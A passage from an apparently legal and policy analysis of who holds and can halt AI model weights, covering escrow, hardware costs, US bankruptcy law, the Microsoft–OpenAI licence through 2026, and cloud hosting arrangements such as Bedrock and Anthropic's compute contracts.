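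Sometimes D can't deposit the weights either, because it doesn't have them. Many AI products consist of prompts and software around another company's model, which the vendor uses through a login. Even if such a vendor deposits everything it has, the escrow agent won't hold a model. L should find out whether D has the weights before it pays for escrow.

The hardware costs more than the deposit. A common server configuration has eight accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That leaves 128 gigabytes, or 16 per accelerator, for everything else, so the server could handle only a limited number of long conversations at once.

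If one of this server's eight accelerators breaks, the service stops, because the other seven have 987 gigabytes, which is too little for the weights. To avoid this, L needs a second server and engineers who can switch over to it at night. Even without a backup, the same weights at two bytes per parameter would need at least 15 accelerators, and Kimi K3's 1,560 gigabytes would need at least 12.

L would have to find all this while D's other customers were looking for the same equipment and engineers. Renting idle servers for years in case D fails would be very expensive. A cheaper plan is an agreement with D's host, H, to keep the model running at L's expense if D stops paying. H already has the files, the machines and a configuration that works. D has to consent in advance, and L would depend on H staying solvent, but the service might continue without a gap. An escrow deposit would then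 be a backup in case H also failed.

### Another copy to steal

D will object that every deposit creates another complete copy of the weights, and that a thief who gets a readable copy needs nothing else from D. Baldia notes that even vendors of ordinary software worry that the customer will fail to keep the code secret or will use it for other purposes. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked its "miqu" model, and an employee of an escrow agent could leak deposited weights in the same way.

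One way to protect the deposit is to encrypt it and split the key among several parties, so that none of them can read it alone. Another is to store it on drives with no network connection. Offline storage conflicts with the daily updates that Codekeeper advertises, but L may not need them, because the version its own product uses might change only a few times a year. L could also accept an older or smaller model that is good enough to keep its business going and less tempting to a thief.

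Compensation from the escrow agent is a weaker answer to the risk of theft. Baldia observes that escrow agents typically resist liability for releasing a deposit, and even an agent that accepted liability for theft probably couldn't cover the cost of a frontier model.

These precautions don't help much after release, when L must be able to read the files. Ryan and Sweet mention escrow agreements that cover several licensees. If fifty customers share such an agreement, one insolvency could put readable weights in fifty more organisations, with nobody left at D to revoke access or repair a flaw. D could reduce this risk by having the agent release the weights only to H's machines, where customers could use the model but not copy it.

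For a model that reads X-rays, the risk is probably worth taking. It is much harder to justify for a frontier model that could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks, because every release would make the model harder to halt. The contract should also cover the case where D stops the service because a government told it to. A clause that releases the weights whenever D fails to perform could, if read literally, put a halted model back into use.

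### Where the files go in a bankruptcy

American companies mostly go bankrupt under Chapter 7 or Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. Under Chapter 7, D would stop operating and a court-appointed trustee would sell what it owns. Under Chapter 11, D's managers would normally keep running the business while they reorganised its debts. Either filing creates an estate that includes D's property "wherever located and by whomever held". That property includes D's rights in the weights, its own drives, and its contracts with hosts and customers.

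A Chapter 7 trustee becomes the new custodian of whatever D controlled, including its logins and keys, and decides whether to pay H's next bill. There may be no engineer left to explain which stored files are the current model. The trustee's job is to raise money for creditors, and the amount raised may depend on keeping the weights secret. Letting the security contracts lapse to save cash could destroy much of the value the trustee has to sell.

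The filing also triggers an automatic stay, which bars creditors from suing D over old debts, seizing its property or taking control of it. H probably also needs the court's permission to cancel its contract with D. Contreras describes a 1987 case in which an appeals court held that a customer had violated the stay by ending its contract with a bankrupt computer company. The stay may thus keep a model online for a while, although someone still has to pay for the electricity and chips.

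The stay is much weaker against someone who already has a copy. Inslaw made PROMIS, a program that helped prosecutors track cases. In April 1983, under a $9.6 million contract, it sent the US Department of Justice tapes containing the code for an enhanced version. Inslaw and the department disagreed about whether the department owed extra for the enhancements. Inslaw filed for bankruptcy in February 1985, and between June 1985 and September 1987 the department installed the enhanced version in 23 more offices. A bankruptcy judge found that this violated the stay and ordered the department to pay nearly $6.8 million for using the software.

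An appeals court reversed the decision in *United States v. Inslaw* (1991). Judge Stephen Williams considered the copies of the program separately from Inslaw's rights in it. The department already had the copies when Inslaw went bankrupt, and it claimed a right to use them. The stay therefore did not forbid it to keep using them, even if a court later found the use unlawful. Inslaw could still bring an ordinary lawsuit for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets.

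Suppose L already had D's weights when D went bankrupt, and then copied them to 23 more servers. L could rely on the same reasoning if it claimed that its licence allowed the copying. The trustee would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit against L, and the estate may not have the money for one.

H could rely on a more recent decision, *Chicago v. Fulton* (2021). Chicago had impounded cars over unpaid fines and kept them after their owners filed for bankruptcy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that merely keeping property does not violate the stay's ban on exercising control over it. A separate section of the Code requires people to hand over property that belongs to the estate, but as Williams noted, a bankrupt company can't use that section when ownership is in dispute. H could probably keep its copy while it argued with the trustee. It would be in a much worse position if it ran the model for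 its own profit with no contractual claim to do so.

### Selling a bankrupt developer's model

A trustee can ask the court to approve a sale of the weights under section 363 of the Code, which lets a buyer take assets free of most claims against the seller. The buyer might be a competitor or a company that D would never have licensed. It gets D's rights and a copy of the files, though not necessarily the only copy.

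Baker Donelson explains that existing licensees' rights under section 365(n) generally survive the sale, so the buyer may have to let them keep using the technology. The energy-services company Schlumberger bought the technology of CellNet, a bankrupt data company, but chose not to take over CellNet's licence contracts. CellNet rejected one of them, and the licensee, BCN, elected to keep using the technology. According to Westermeier, BCN's royalties of 3 percent of gross revenue went to CellNet rather than Schlumberger.

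D may also have built its model by retraining another company's weights under a licence. Bankruptcy law lets a trustee transfer many contracts despite a clause forbidding it, but not when other law excuses the other party from dealing with anyone but the debtor. Courts have applied this exception to non-exclusive patent and copyright licences. A licensor of weights would want the same protection, but its position is less secure because of the uncertainty over copyright in weights.

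If the exception does apply, D may be unable to keep the licence even for its own use. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a split among the courts. The Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits don't let a bankrupt company continue a licence that it could not transfer without consent, even if the company has no plan to transfer it. The First and Fifth Circuits consider whether the company actually intends to transfer the licence. Delaware, where many American companies file for bankruptcy, is in the Third Circuit, so a start-up that files there could need the original developer's consent to keep using its main product.

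A free-and-clear sale also gives the buyer little protection from copyright owners. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* explains that the sale can shield the buyer from liability for D's past conduct, but not necessarily for the buyer's later use of the model. Under the Munich court's approach, a buyer that stored a model in Germany could itself be infringing copyright if the model had memorised songs. D may also lose its training data licences when it becomes insolvent, and Spencer Fane notes that courts haven't decided whether this would make the finished model unlawful to use.

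User data is another problem, mainly in training sets and chat logs. The genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 and sought to sell data about millions of customers. State attorneys general and the FTC intervened, and an independent privacy ombudsman examined the plan. The court approved a sale to a nonprofit affiliated with the company's founder, but held that state privacy laws still applied. A trustee could face similar objections to selling D's chat logs along with its weights.

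Judges have yet to apply most of these rules to an AI model. Morgan Lewis wrote in June 2026 that there had been "virtually no" bankruptcy cases about AI assets. The most prominent AI failure was Builder.ai, which offered to build apps with AI. Its parent company, Engineer.ai, filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware on 2 June 2025. Both law firms say the case mainly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's AI. The case did little to settle whether weights count as intellectual property in a bankruptcy, or what a buyer of them would get.

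### When the host, the agent or the licensee fails

A developer has less protection when its host goes bankrupt than a licensee has when the developer does. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code applies only if the bankrupt company is the licensor, and the House Judiciary Committee wrote that courts should not extend it to other kinds of contract, even by analogy. The host's trustee can reject the hosting contract and leave the developer with a claim for damages.

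D's rights in the weights don't pass to H's creditors merely because the files are on H's disks. But the disks usually belong to H, and the stay prevents D from simply taking them. D also can't cancel the contract solely because H is insolvent. If D's login still works, D should copy anything it doesn't have elsewhere. Once the trustee turns off the power, D will need the trustee's cooperation or a court order to get the files.

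D may worry more about the copy left on H's servers than about the interruption. Someone who buys the servers could find D's weights on them, so D should ask the court to exclude its files from the sale and to have the disks wiped before the sale. If D encrypted the files and kept the keys elsewhere, a disk that was missed is much less dangerous.

The escrow agent can also become insolvent. Baldia recommends a clause that lets D and L end the agreement if the agent files for bankruptcy. Contreras points out that such clauses are common but generally invalid under American bankruptcy law, so D and L may have to ask a court for the deposit.

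If L goes bankrupt, D will object to any transfer of L's licence, and may well succeed. But L's trustee will also sell L's computers, and unless someone wipes them first, the buyer could get a copy of D's weights.

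## The Microsoft and OpenAI licence from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft is the best-documented real counterpart to L, the licensee with its own copy of the weights. It has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, runs them in its own data centres and sells access to its own customers. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued both companies over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the trial made public several documents about the licence.

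### The first licences

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI wrote in a post at the time that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI [artificial general intelligence] technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) compares this post with the companies' later ones. The 36-page contract from 2019, which became a trial exhibit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

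In September 2020 OpenAI announced that Microsoft could use GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in its own products (OpenAI, 2020). Everyone else would continue to send text to the model and get text back through OpenAI's API. Only Microsoft would have access to the underlying code, according to *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020).

The announcement left open whether Microsoft would receive the weights or only better access to them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk in a text message the next month, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products". The message is Exhibit 105 in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). It is good evidence because Altman was in a position to know and wrote it privately, years before the lawsuit. At two bytes per parameter, the copy would have been about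 350 gigabytes.

Altman added that OpenAI could still release its own work. This did not reassure Musk, who had already written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In another message in 2023, he worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

### The AGI clause

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it rights only to technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025).

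People have described the effect of an AGI declaration in two ways. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. OpenAI's website long gave a narrower version, in which the licence excluded an AGI system but still covered earlier technology. The difference matters for custody because Microsoft could have kept selling GPT-4 after OpenAI announced AGI under the narrower version, but would have had to stop under the broader one.

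Even under the broader version, a declaration would have changed what Microsoft was allowed to do with its files, but would not by itself have removed them or stopped Microsoft from using them. If Microsoft had disputed the declaration, OpenAI would have had to ask a court or arbitrator to decide whether a computer system outperformed people at most valuable work. That could have taken months of expert testimony, with the model still running.

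The companies also seem to have changed the test for AGI without telling the public. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Anyone relying on the published definition would have misjudged how close Microsoft was to losing its rights.

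### The November 2023 crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and gave Microsoft almost no notice. That day Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that the company's agreement with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need" (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*). On Sunday he announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would join Microsoft with some colleagues to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow them. By Tuesday night OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back under a new board.

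During the crisis, Nadella told the podcaster Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the people, the computing power, the data and all the rights it needed. "We are below them, above them, around them," he said, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft confident of its AI setup, CEO says, not reliant on OpenAI*. He said he did not want any Microsoft customer to worry if OpenAI disappeared the next day.

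Nadella was trying to calm customers and investors, so he probably exaggerated somewhat, but his claim about existing models is plausible. Microsoft had the licence, the machines and paying customers, and its service could run those models without OpenAI's staff.

His claim that Microsoft had the people is weaker. Microsoft had its own AI researchers, but it had just offered jobs to OpenAI's leaders, which suggests it could not easily build the next model without them. In court in May 2026, he testified that Microsoft had left much of the development of its core technology to OpenAI and was "taking a massive dependency" on it, according to the technology news site GeekWire. He said Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had gone without. In an internal email from April 2022, he had worried that Microsoft would become IBM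 and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had built the personal computer in the early 1980s but let Microsoft supply its operating system, which turned out to be the better business.

Nadella also had an incentive in court, since Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI betray its mission. He told jurors that Microsoft had broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Still, his two accounts are compatible, because in 2023 Microsoft could probably have served GPT-4 for years without OpenAI but depended on it for later models.

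The crisis is less informative about who can halt a model, because nobody tried to halt one. If the board had decided that weekend to withdraw GPT-4, it could have told OpenAI's staff to shut down ChatGPT and the company's API, but it had no obvious way to shut down the copies that Microsoft ran for its own customers.

### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The two signed a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) summarised on 28 October. Microsoft ended up with about 27 percent of the new company and these rights:

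- Its rights to models and products run through 2032. They now include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent expert panel must verify the declaration.
- Its rights to "research IP" last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first.
- Research IP means "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". It includes models intended only for internal deployment or research.
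- Apart from those models, research IP excludes model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code and anything related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft keeps its rights to these.
- It has no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

Research IP has the shorter term, so excluding the weights from it lets Microsoft use them for longer. The exclusion is easy to misread as a loss for Microsoft. Lockwood, in notes on the announcement, found the wording unclear and asked whether Microsoft had rights to both kinds of IP on different terms, which is the most natural reading. By 2031 Microsoft should still have rights to the weights and inference code of OpenAI's released models, but no longer to the methods OpenAI used to develop them.

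Microsoft has more limited rights to models that OpenAI keeps for itself. If OpenAI trains a powerful model in 2031 and uses it only for its own research, Microsoft will have no right to it under these terms. The summary does not cover a model that OpenAI trains for release and then withholds, perhaps because it failed a safety test. OpenAI could call it an internal model, and Microsoft could reply that OpenAI had intended to sell it. A right to use a model also does not necessarily oblige OpenAI to send the files by a particular date.

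Microsoft's licence was to remain exclusive until AGI, as was its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API. Just after OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that even "stateless" API calls to OpenAI's models arising from that partnership would run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A stateless API keeps no information between requests. An Amazon customer might therefore have used an OpenAI model without Amazon holding its weights. Microsoft hinted that it might challenge the Amazon deal but did not sue, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

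### The April 2026 amendment

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. New products would still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft could not and chose not to support them.

| Term | October 2025 summary | April 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
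| OpenAI's API | Only on Azure until AGI | On any cloud |
| Research IP | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Guardrails for models after AGI | "Appropriate" ones | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, with a cap, whatever happens to the technology |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Not described | Ends |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). The companies did not disclose the cap on these payments, which The Information later put at $38 billion.

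Willison and Foley both concluded that the AGI clause was dead, which is true for the money and the exclusive rights. Microsoft's basic right to use the models had already stopped depending on AGI in October, when the licence was extended to later models. But Microsoft's rights to research IP also had an AGI deadline, which the April announcement did not mention. If that deadline survives, a finding of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods, though not to its released models.

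Losing exclusivity did not weaken Microsoft's control of its own copies. Two days later, Nadella told analysts that Microsoft had a frontier model with all the IP rights "all the way to '32 and we fully plan to exploit it", according to *Satya Nadella says he's ready to 'exploit' the new OpenAI deal*. The amendment may have made OpenAI's models harder to halt, because more companies could now host them.

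### Running the models and building their successors

Microsoft has nearly everything it needs to keep existing OpenAI models running: the machines, experienced engineers, and rights to the weights, architecture and inference code. It also has rights to the fine-tuning code, so it could adapt a model or repair some of its faults. If OpenAI closed, Microsoft's customers might see no change in service for some time.

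Microsoft would need more to build a successor. The October summary covers fine-tuning code but leaves out the training data and the code for the initial, much more expensive stage of training. "Confidential methods" might include some of this, at least until 2030. Written methods also leave out much of what experienced researchers know, such as which failed experiments are worth trying again. That is presumably one reason Nadella was keen to hire Altman's colleagues.

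Until October 2025, Microsoft was barred from pursuing AGI on its own before 2030, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. The new agreement removed that restriction, but if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone has declared it, the resulting models are subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI described these limits as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, but gave no figure. Since training runs keep growing, the limits could matter well before 2032.

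Microsoft soon began to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. By November 2025 it had set up a laboratory to train its own advanced models, according to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella's Dwarkesh interview reveals Microsoft's AI strategy* (2025). Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the company presented in-house frontier models in June 2026. Microsoft probably would not have spent so much on this if a copy of OpenAI's weights were enough. An old model remains useful for summarising meetings, but customers who want the best model will leave if Microsoft can't offer them a new one.

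### Whether OpenAI could halt a model that Microsoft serves

Suppose OpenAI discovers a dangerous flaw in a model and stops running it everywhere it can, but Microsoft still offers the model to its Azure customers.

OpenAI probably can't switch that service off directly. Microsoft has long stated in its documentation for business customers that it hosts the models itself and that the service does not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft also sets its own dates for retiring OpenAI models. A hidden technical control is possible, but neither company has mentioned one, and Microsoft would have had little reason to accept it.

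OpenAI would therefore start by asking Microsoft. Microsoft would have good reasons to agree, because its customers could be harmed and it could be sued for ignoring a warning from the model's developer. It also owns a large part of OpenAI. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. An informal request might be enough if the flaw were serious and well documented.

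Microsoft might disagree with OpenAI, either because its engineers considered the flaw minor or because it suspected that OpenAI wanted to move customers to its own service. OpenAI would then need a legal right to make Microsoft stop, and the two announcements leave out most of the relevant terms.

| Possible basis for a halt | What the companies have announced | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
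| Safety guardrails | Required for models after AGI | What they are, who enforces them, and whether they apply to earlier models |
| Withdrawal of a model | Nothing | Whether OpenAI can recall a version, and how much notice it must give |
| Termination for breach | Nothing | What counts as a breach, and whether Microsoft must then delete its copies |
| Expiry | Rights run through 2032 | What happens to the files afterwards |
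| Disputes | A panel verifies AGI | Who decides other disputes, and whether Microsoft can keep serving the model meanwhile |

If the contract lets OpenAI recall a dangerous version, OpenAI could ask for an injunction and would have a fairly strong case. Microsoft is a large American company that would obey a court. Without such a term, OpenAI would be asking a judge to stop Microsoft from doing what the licence allows. Microsoft negotiated its rights over years and paid billions of dollars for them, so it seems unlikely to have let OpenAI cancel them at will. But that is a guess, and the guardrails clause might well contain a recall procedure.

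OpenAI could also refuse to supply its next model until Microsoft gave way. This would put real pressure on Microsoft, but the pressure would take months to build. If the licence requires OpenAI to deliver new models, refusing would also breach it.

A government that got an order against OpenAI alone, such as the one Florida has requested, would face the same problem. It would probably need to sue Microsoft as well to stop the service Microsoft runs under its own licence.

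### What announcements leave out

Companies write these posts for customers and investors, and they have good reason to leave out the clauses that cover a breakdown in their relationship. A sentence such as "Microsoft will continue to have a license" gives the term of the right but not its exceptions. Outsiders also can't tell whether a side letter has changed an announced term, just as they couldn't in 2023, when the companies adopted the profit test for AGI. Even the full contract would not show which files Microsoft has today. The best public evidence of that is still Altman's text message, which is about a model from 2020.

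Apple's deal with Google raises the same difficulty. In a joint statement in January 2026, the companies said that Apple would base the next generation of its own models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. They also said that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute servers, which suggests that Apple would hold the weights of at least some models derived from Gemini. But they did not say whether Apple would receive Gemini's own weights, or whether Google could require Apple to stop using a model it had already installed.

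## Models running on another company's cloud

Microsoft holds its own licence to run OpenAI's models. Most hosts have no such rights and only rent machines to the developer. Anthropic gets most of its computing this way. The cloud companies it pays own the data centres and chips that Claude runs on (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

How much control a cloud host has over a developer's model depends on who operates the service. The developer may rent the host's machines and run the service itself. Or the host may offer a managed service, in which it sells access to the model from accounts it controls.

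### Rented machines and managed services

When a company rents machines from a cloud provider to run its model, its own engineers copy the weights onto them, start the program, choose which version customers get and keep the logs. Either the company or the provider can stop the model. The provider can see how much power and network traffic the machines use, but normally not what they are computing. It may still be able to read the weights through its control of the hardware, unless the company uses chips designed to hide them.

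With a managed service, H's engineers operate the copy and H's customers may never deal with D at all.

| Power | D rents H's machines | H sells a managed service |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the stored weights | D, and possibly H | H, while D has only its own copies elsewhere |
| Starting or stopping the service | Either of them | H, though D can ask |
| Changing the version | D | H, once D supplies a new one |
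| Seeing customers' prompts and answers | D | Usually not D, and H only in some cases |

### Inside Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a managed service called Bedrock. AWS keeps a separate "model deployment account" for each developer, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies it and the software that runs it into that account, which the developer can't access. Poolside, which sells its models through Bedrock, tells customers that the models are stored there encrypted. The encryption would help if someone stole a disk, but AWS's systems still have to decrypt the weights to run them.

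AWS designed this separation to protect its customers' privacy. A bank may not want D to read its prompts, and D can't read them without access to the account. Without that access, D also can't shut down the copy on Bedrock itself. If D found a dangerous flaw in its model, it could shut down its own service within minutes but would have to ask AWS to shut down the Bedrock copy. AWS would probably agree quickly, and its contract with D may require it to.

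D also has trouble seeing how people use its model on Bedrock. AWS generally doesn't share customers' prompts or the model's answers with developers, but it once offered a setting that let Bedrock keep this data and pass it to the developer. Customers had to accept the setting to use certain models. AWS's *Data retention* now describes that setting as "legacy". In its place, AWS staff may review prompts and answers without showing them to the developer, and some developers require this review before they allow access to their models.

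AWS also runs automated checks for breaches of its own rules or the developer's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. So the developer can write a usage policy for Bedrock, but depends on AWS to notice when a customer breaks the policy and to cut that customer off.

These documents are AWS's privacy promises to its customers, and the changes to data sharing show that AWS revises them. They are reasonably good evidence of how Bedrock normally works, but weaker evidence of what AWS could do in an emergency, because a company that controls the accounts can presumably change who has access to them.

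Google Cloud also sells Claude as a managed service on its own machines, so its control over those copies is probably similar. In Foundry, Microsoft's model catalogue, Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself. But when it added Claude in November 2025, Anthropic's documentation described the models as running on Anthropic's infrastructure, with Microsoft handling access and billing. Customers comparing the two might not have realised that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models running without OpenAI, but could not keep Claude running without Anthropic.

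### When a host may suspend a customer

Cloud companies give themselves broad rights to stop serving a customer. Under AWS's standard customer agreement, AWS can suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the customer breaks the agreement, doesn't pay, creates a security risk or could expose AWS to legal liability. AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or a government request. Under Google Cloud's standard terms, a customer normally has 24 hours to fix a breach of the acceptable-use policy, but Google can suspend service immediately when the law requires it.

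The legal-liability clause is probably the most important one in a dispute over a model, because it lets H suspend D without waiting for a court order. A credible letter threatening to sue H may be enough to make it do so, even if H would have won the case.

Suspension usually leaves the files where they are, so D can resume once the problem is solved. After an ordinary termination, AWS's standard terms let a customer retrieve its data for 30 days, but only if the customer has paid everything it owes. That condition gives AWS, by contract, much of what a lien would.

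A developer that spends billions of dollars negotiates changes to the standard terms. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. These agreements run into the 2030s. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end any of them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, although it can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal if the capacity never arrives.

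Anthropic could therefore stop running Claude at one of these hosts immediately, but it would have to keep paying, so a dispute with a host would be very expensive for it. The dispute would also hurt the host, which would be turning away one of its largest customers.

### The SpaceX agreement

SpaceX owns two large data-centre clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, through its merger with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In May 2026 it agreed to rent capacity in both to Anthropic, whose models compete with xAI's Grok. SpaceX's first public prospectus put the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Under the termination clause quoted by Willison (2026), either party may end the agreements "upon 90 days' notice."

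A week later, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had agreed only to a six-month lease, which the prospectus had not mentioned, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, quotes him describing "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He added that he had told Anthropic "we might need it back" if computing power became very scarce.

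SpaceX then amended its prospectus to say that either side could give 90 days' notice "[a]fter the initial three-month period", according to Robonomics's *SpaceX*, which compares the old and new versions. Three months plus 90 days is about six months, which fits Musk's figure for the minimum term. Taken literally, though, his post would have guaranteed Anthropic nine months, because he put the notice period after the 180 days.

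By October the deal had grown, and Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX on terms extending into 2029. Zinner reports that the monthly bill should reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can cancel one agreement until January 2027 or the other until March 2027. After that, either side can leave on 90 days' written notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that if SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would lose the first block of capacity by early April and the second by the end of May.

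In May, Musk also wrote that SpaceX could take back its computing capacity if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity", according to Fortune (2026). The companies' press release did not mention such a right, and it is unclear whether the contract contains it. A summary in a prospectus could easily leave out a clause of this kind. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share offerings, asked SpaceX what thought it had given to filing the agreement itself.

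If the clause exists, it matters most during the protected periods, when SpaceX otherwise can't cancel. Anthropic would presumably dispute any finding that Claude had harmed humanity, and a judge would have little guidance on what the phrase means. After the protected periods, SpaceX can cancel with 90 days' notice for any reason, including wanting the chips for Grok, so it would need the clause only to act sooner. Musk could make that decision more or less alone, since SpaceX expected him to hold about 82 percent of the votes after its share offering (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

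The main thing holding SpaceX back is the revenue it would lose. An unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, provided $5.03 billion, or 34.5 percent, of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX could probably rent the chips to someone else, but it would go without that revenue until it did.

If SpaceX had withdrawn, Claude would have lost some computing capacity but kept running. Anthropic would have moved the work elsewhere or served fewer customers.

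### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to its business in a prospectus, so a prospectus is more candid than most corporate announcements. But the company's lawyers have an incentive to list every conceivable risk, so including a risk doesn't indicate how likely it is.

Anthropic's prospectus describes its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex". All three supply it with computing, own part of it, buy its models and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports two warnings that follow from this. The hosts could "prioritize their own compute needs" in a shortage, and they may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business that helps them compete. Neither warning involves a host misusing the weights, but a host can hurt a developer quite badly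 just by allocating its chips to someone else.

An amended version filed in early November added a warning that contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if financing falls through for hosts that borrow to build. In the same filing, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in commitments of all kinds, according to Cape Fear Advisors. About $213.8 billion of that depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or can be terminated. A $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building.

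Anthropic leases chips for dedicated data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct, which should give it more control than renting from a competitor. But outside partners will obtain the sites and power and manage the data centres day to day, so the people with physical access to the machines will still work for other companies.

### What it takes to move

Suppose H gives D 90 days' notice. Moving the files is the easy part, and D probably has copies at other hosts already.

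D first needs spare accelerators. If D has four hosts of equal size and uses 75 percent of the capacity at each, the other three can just absorb the work of one that leaves. At 90 percent, D loses a sixth of its service.

It can do better by sacrificing research. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Zinner puts its whole computing bill for those months at 55 percent of $16.3 billion in revenue, or about $9 billion. Roughly three-quarters of the bill therefore went to other work, mostly developing new models. Anthropic could in principle pause much of that work and use the chips to keep Claude online. This would protect its current customers but delay its next model.

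Building new capacity takes almost everyone longer than 90 days. According to SpaceX's prospectus, a new 100-megawatt data centre normally takes about two years. SpaceX opened the first part of Colossus in 122 days, inside an existing factory, and the first part of Colossus II in 91. A developer with 90 days' notice would need somebody to start immediately and match SpaceX's fastest reported time.

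The available chips may also be different. Claude runs on Nvidia and AMD processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, each of which needs its own low-level software. A developer that has used only Nvidia's chips has to rewrite and test a lot of code before it can serve a large model on TPUs. Testing can miss small errors. In 2025, Anthropic traced part of a weeks-long decline in the quality of Claude's answers to faults that affected only its TPU servers.

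Anthropic has already done most of this work. Forlini describes a layer of software that distributes jobs among the different chips and hosts. Anthropic told investors that this layer had taken "years of significant investment to build". SpaceX, which also rents some computing from other cloud companies, is more exposed when it is the customer. It warns in its prospectus that losing one of these providers could mean "significant delays" and the cost of redesigning its products for another.

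### How far the EU Data Act helps

The Data Act is an EU law that, among other things, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. Most of it has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Particle.news' *EU Data Act Takes Effect, Forcing Easier Cloud Switching*. It gives a customer these rights:

- It can start a switch with no more than two months' notice, even in the middle of a fixed term.
- The provider must then normally complete the switch within 30 days. Deloitte Legal notes that this can stretch to seven months in exceptional cases.
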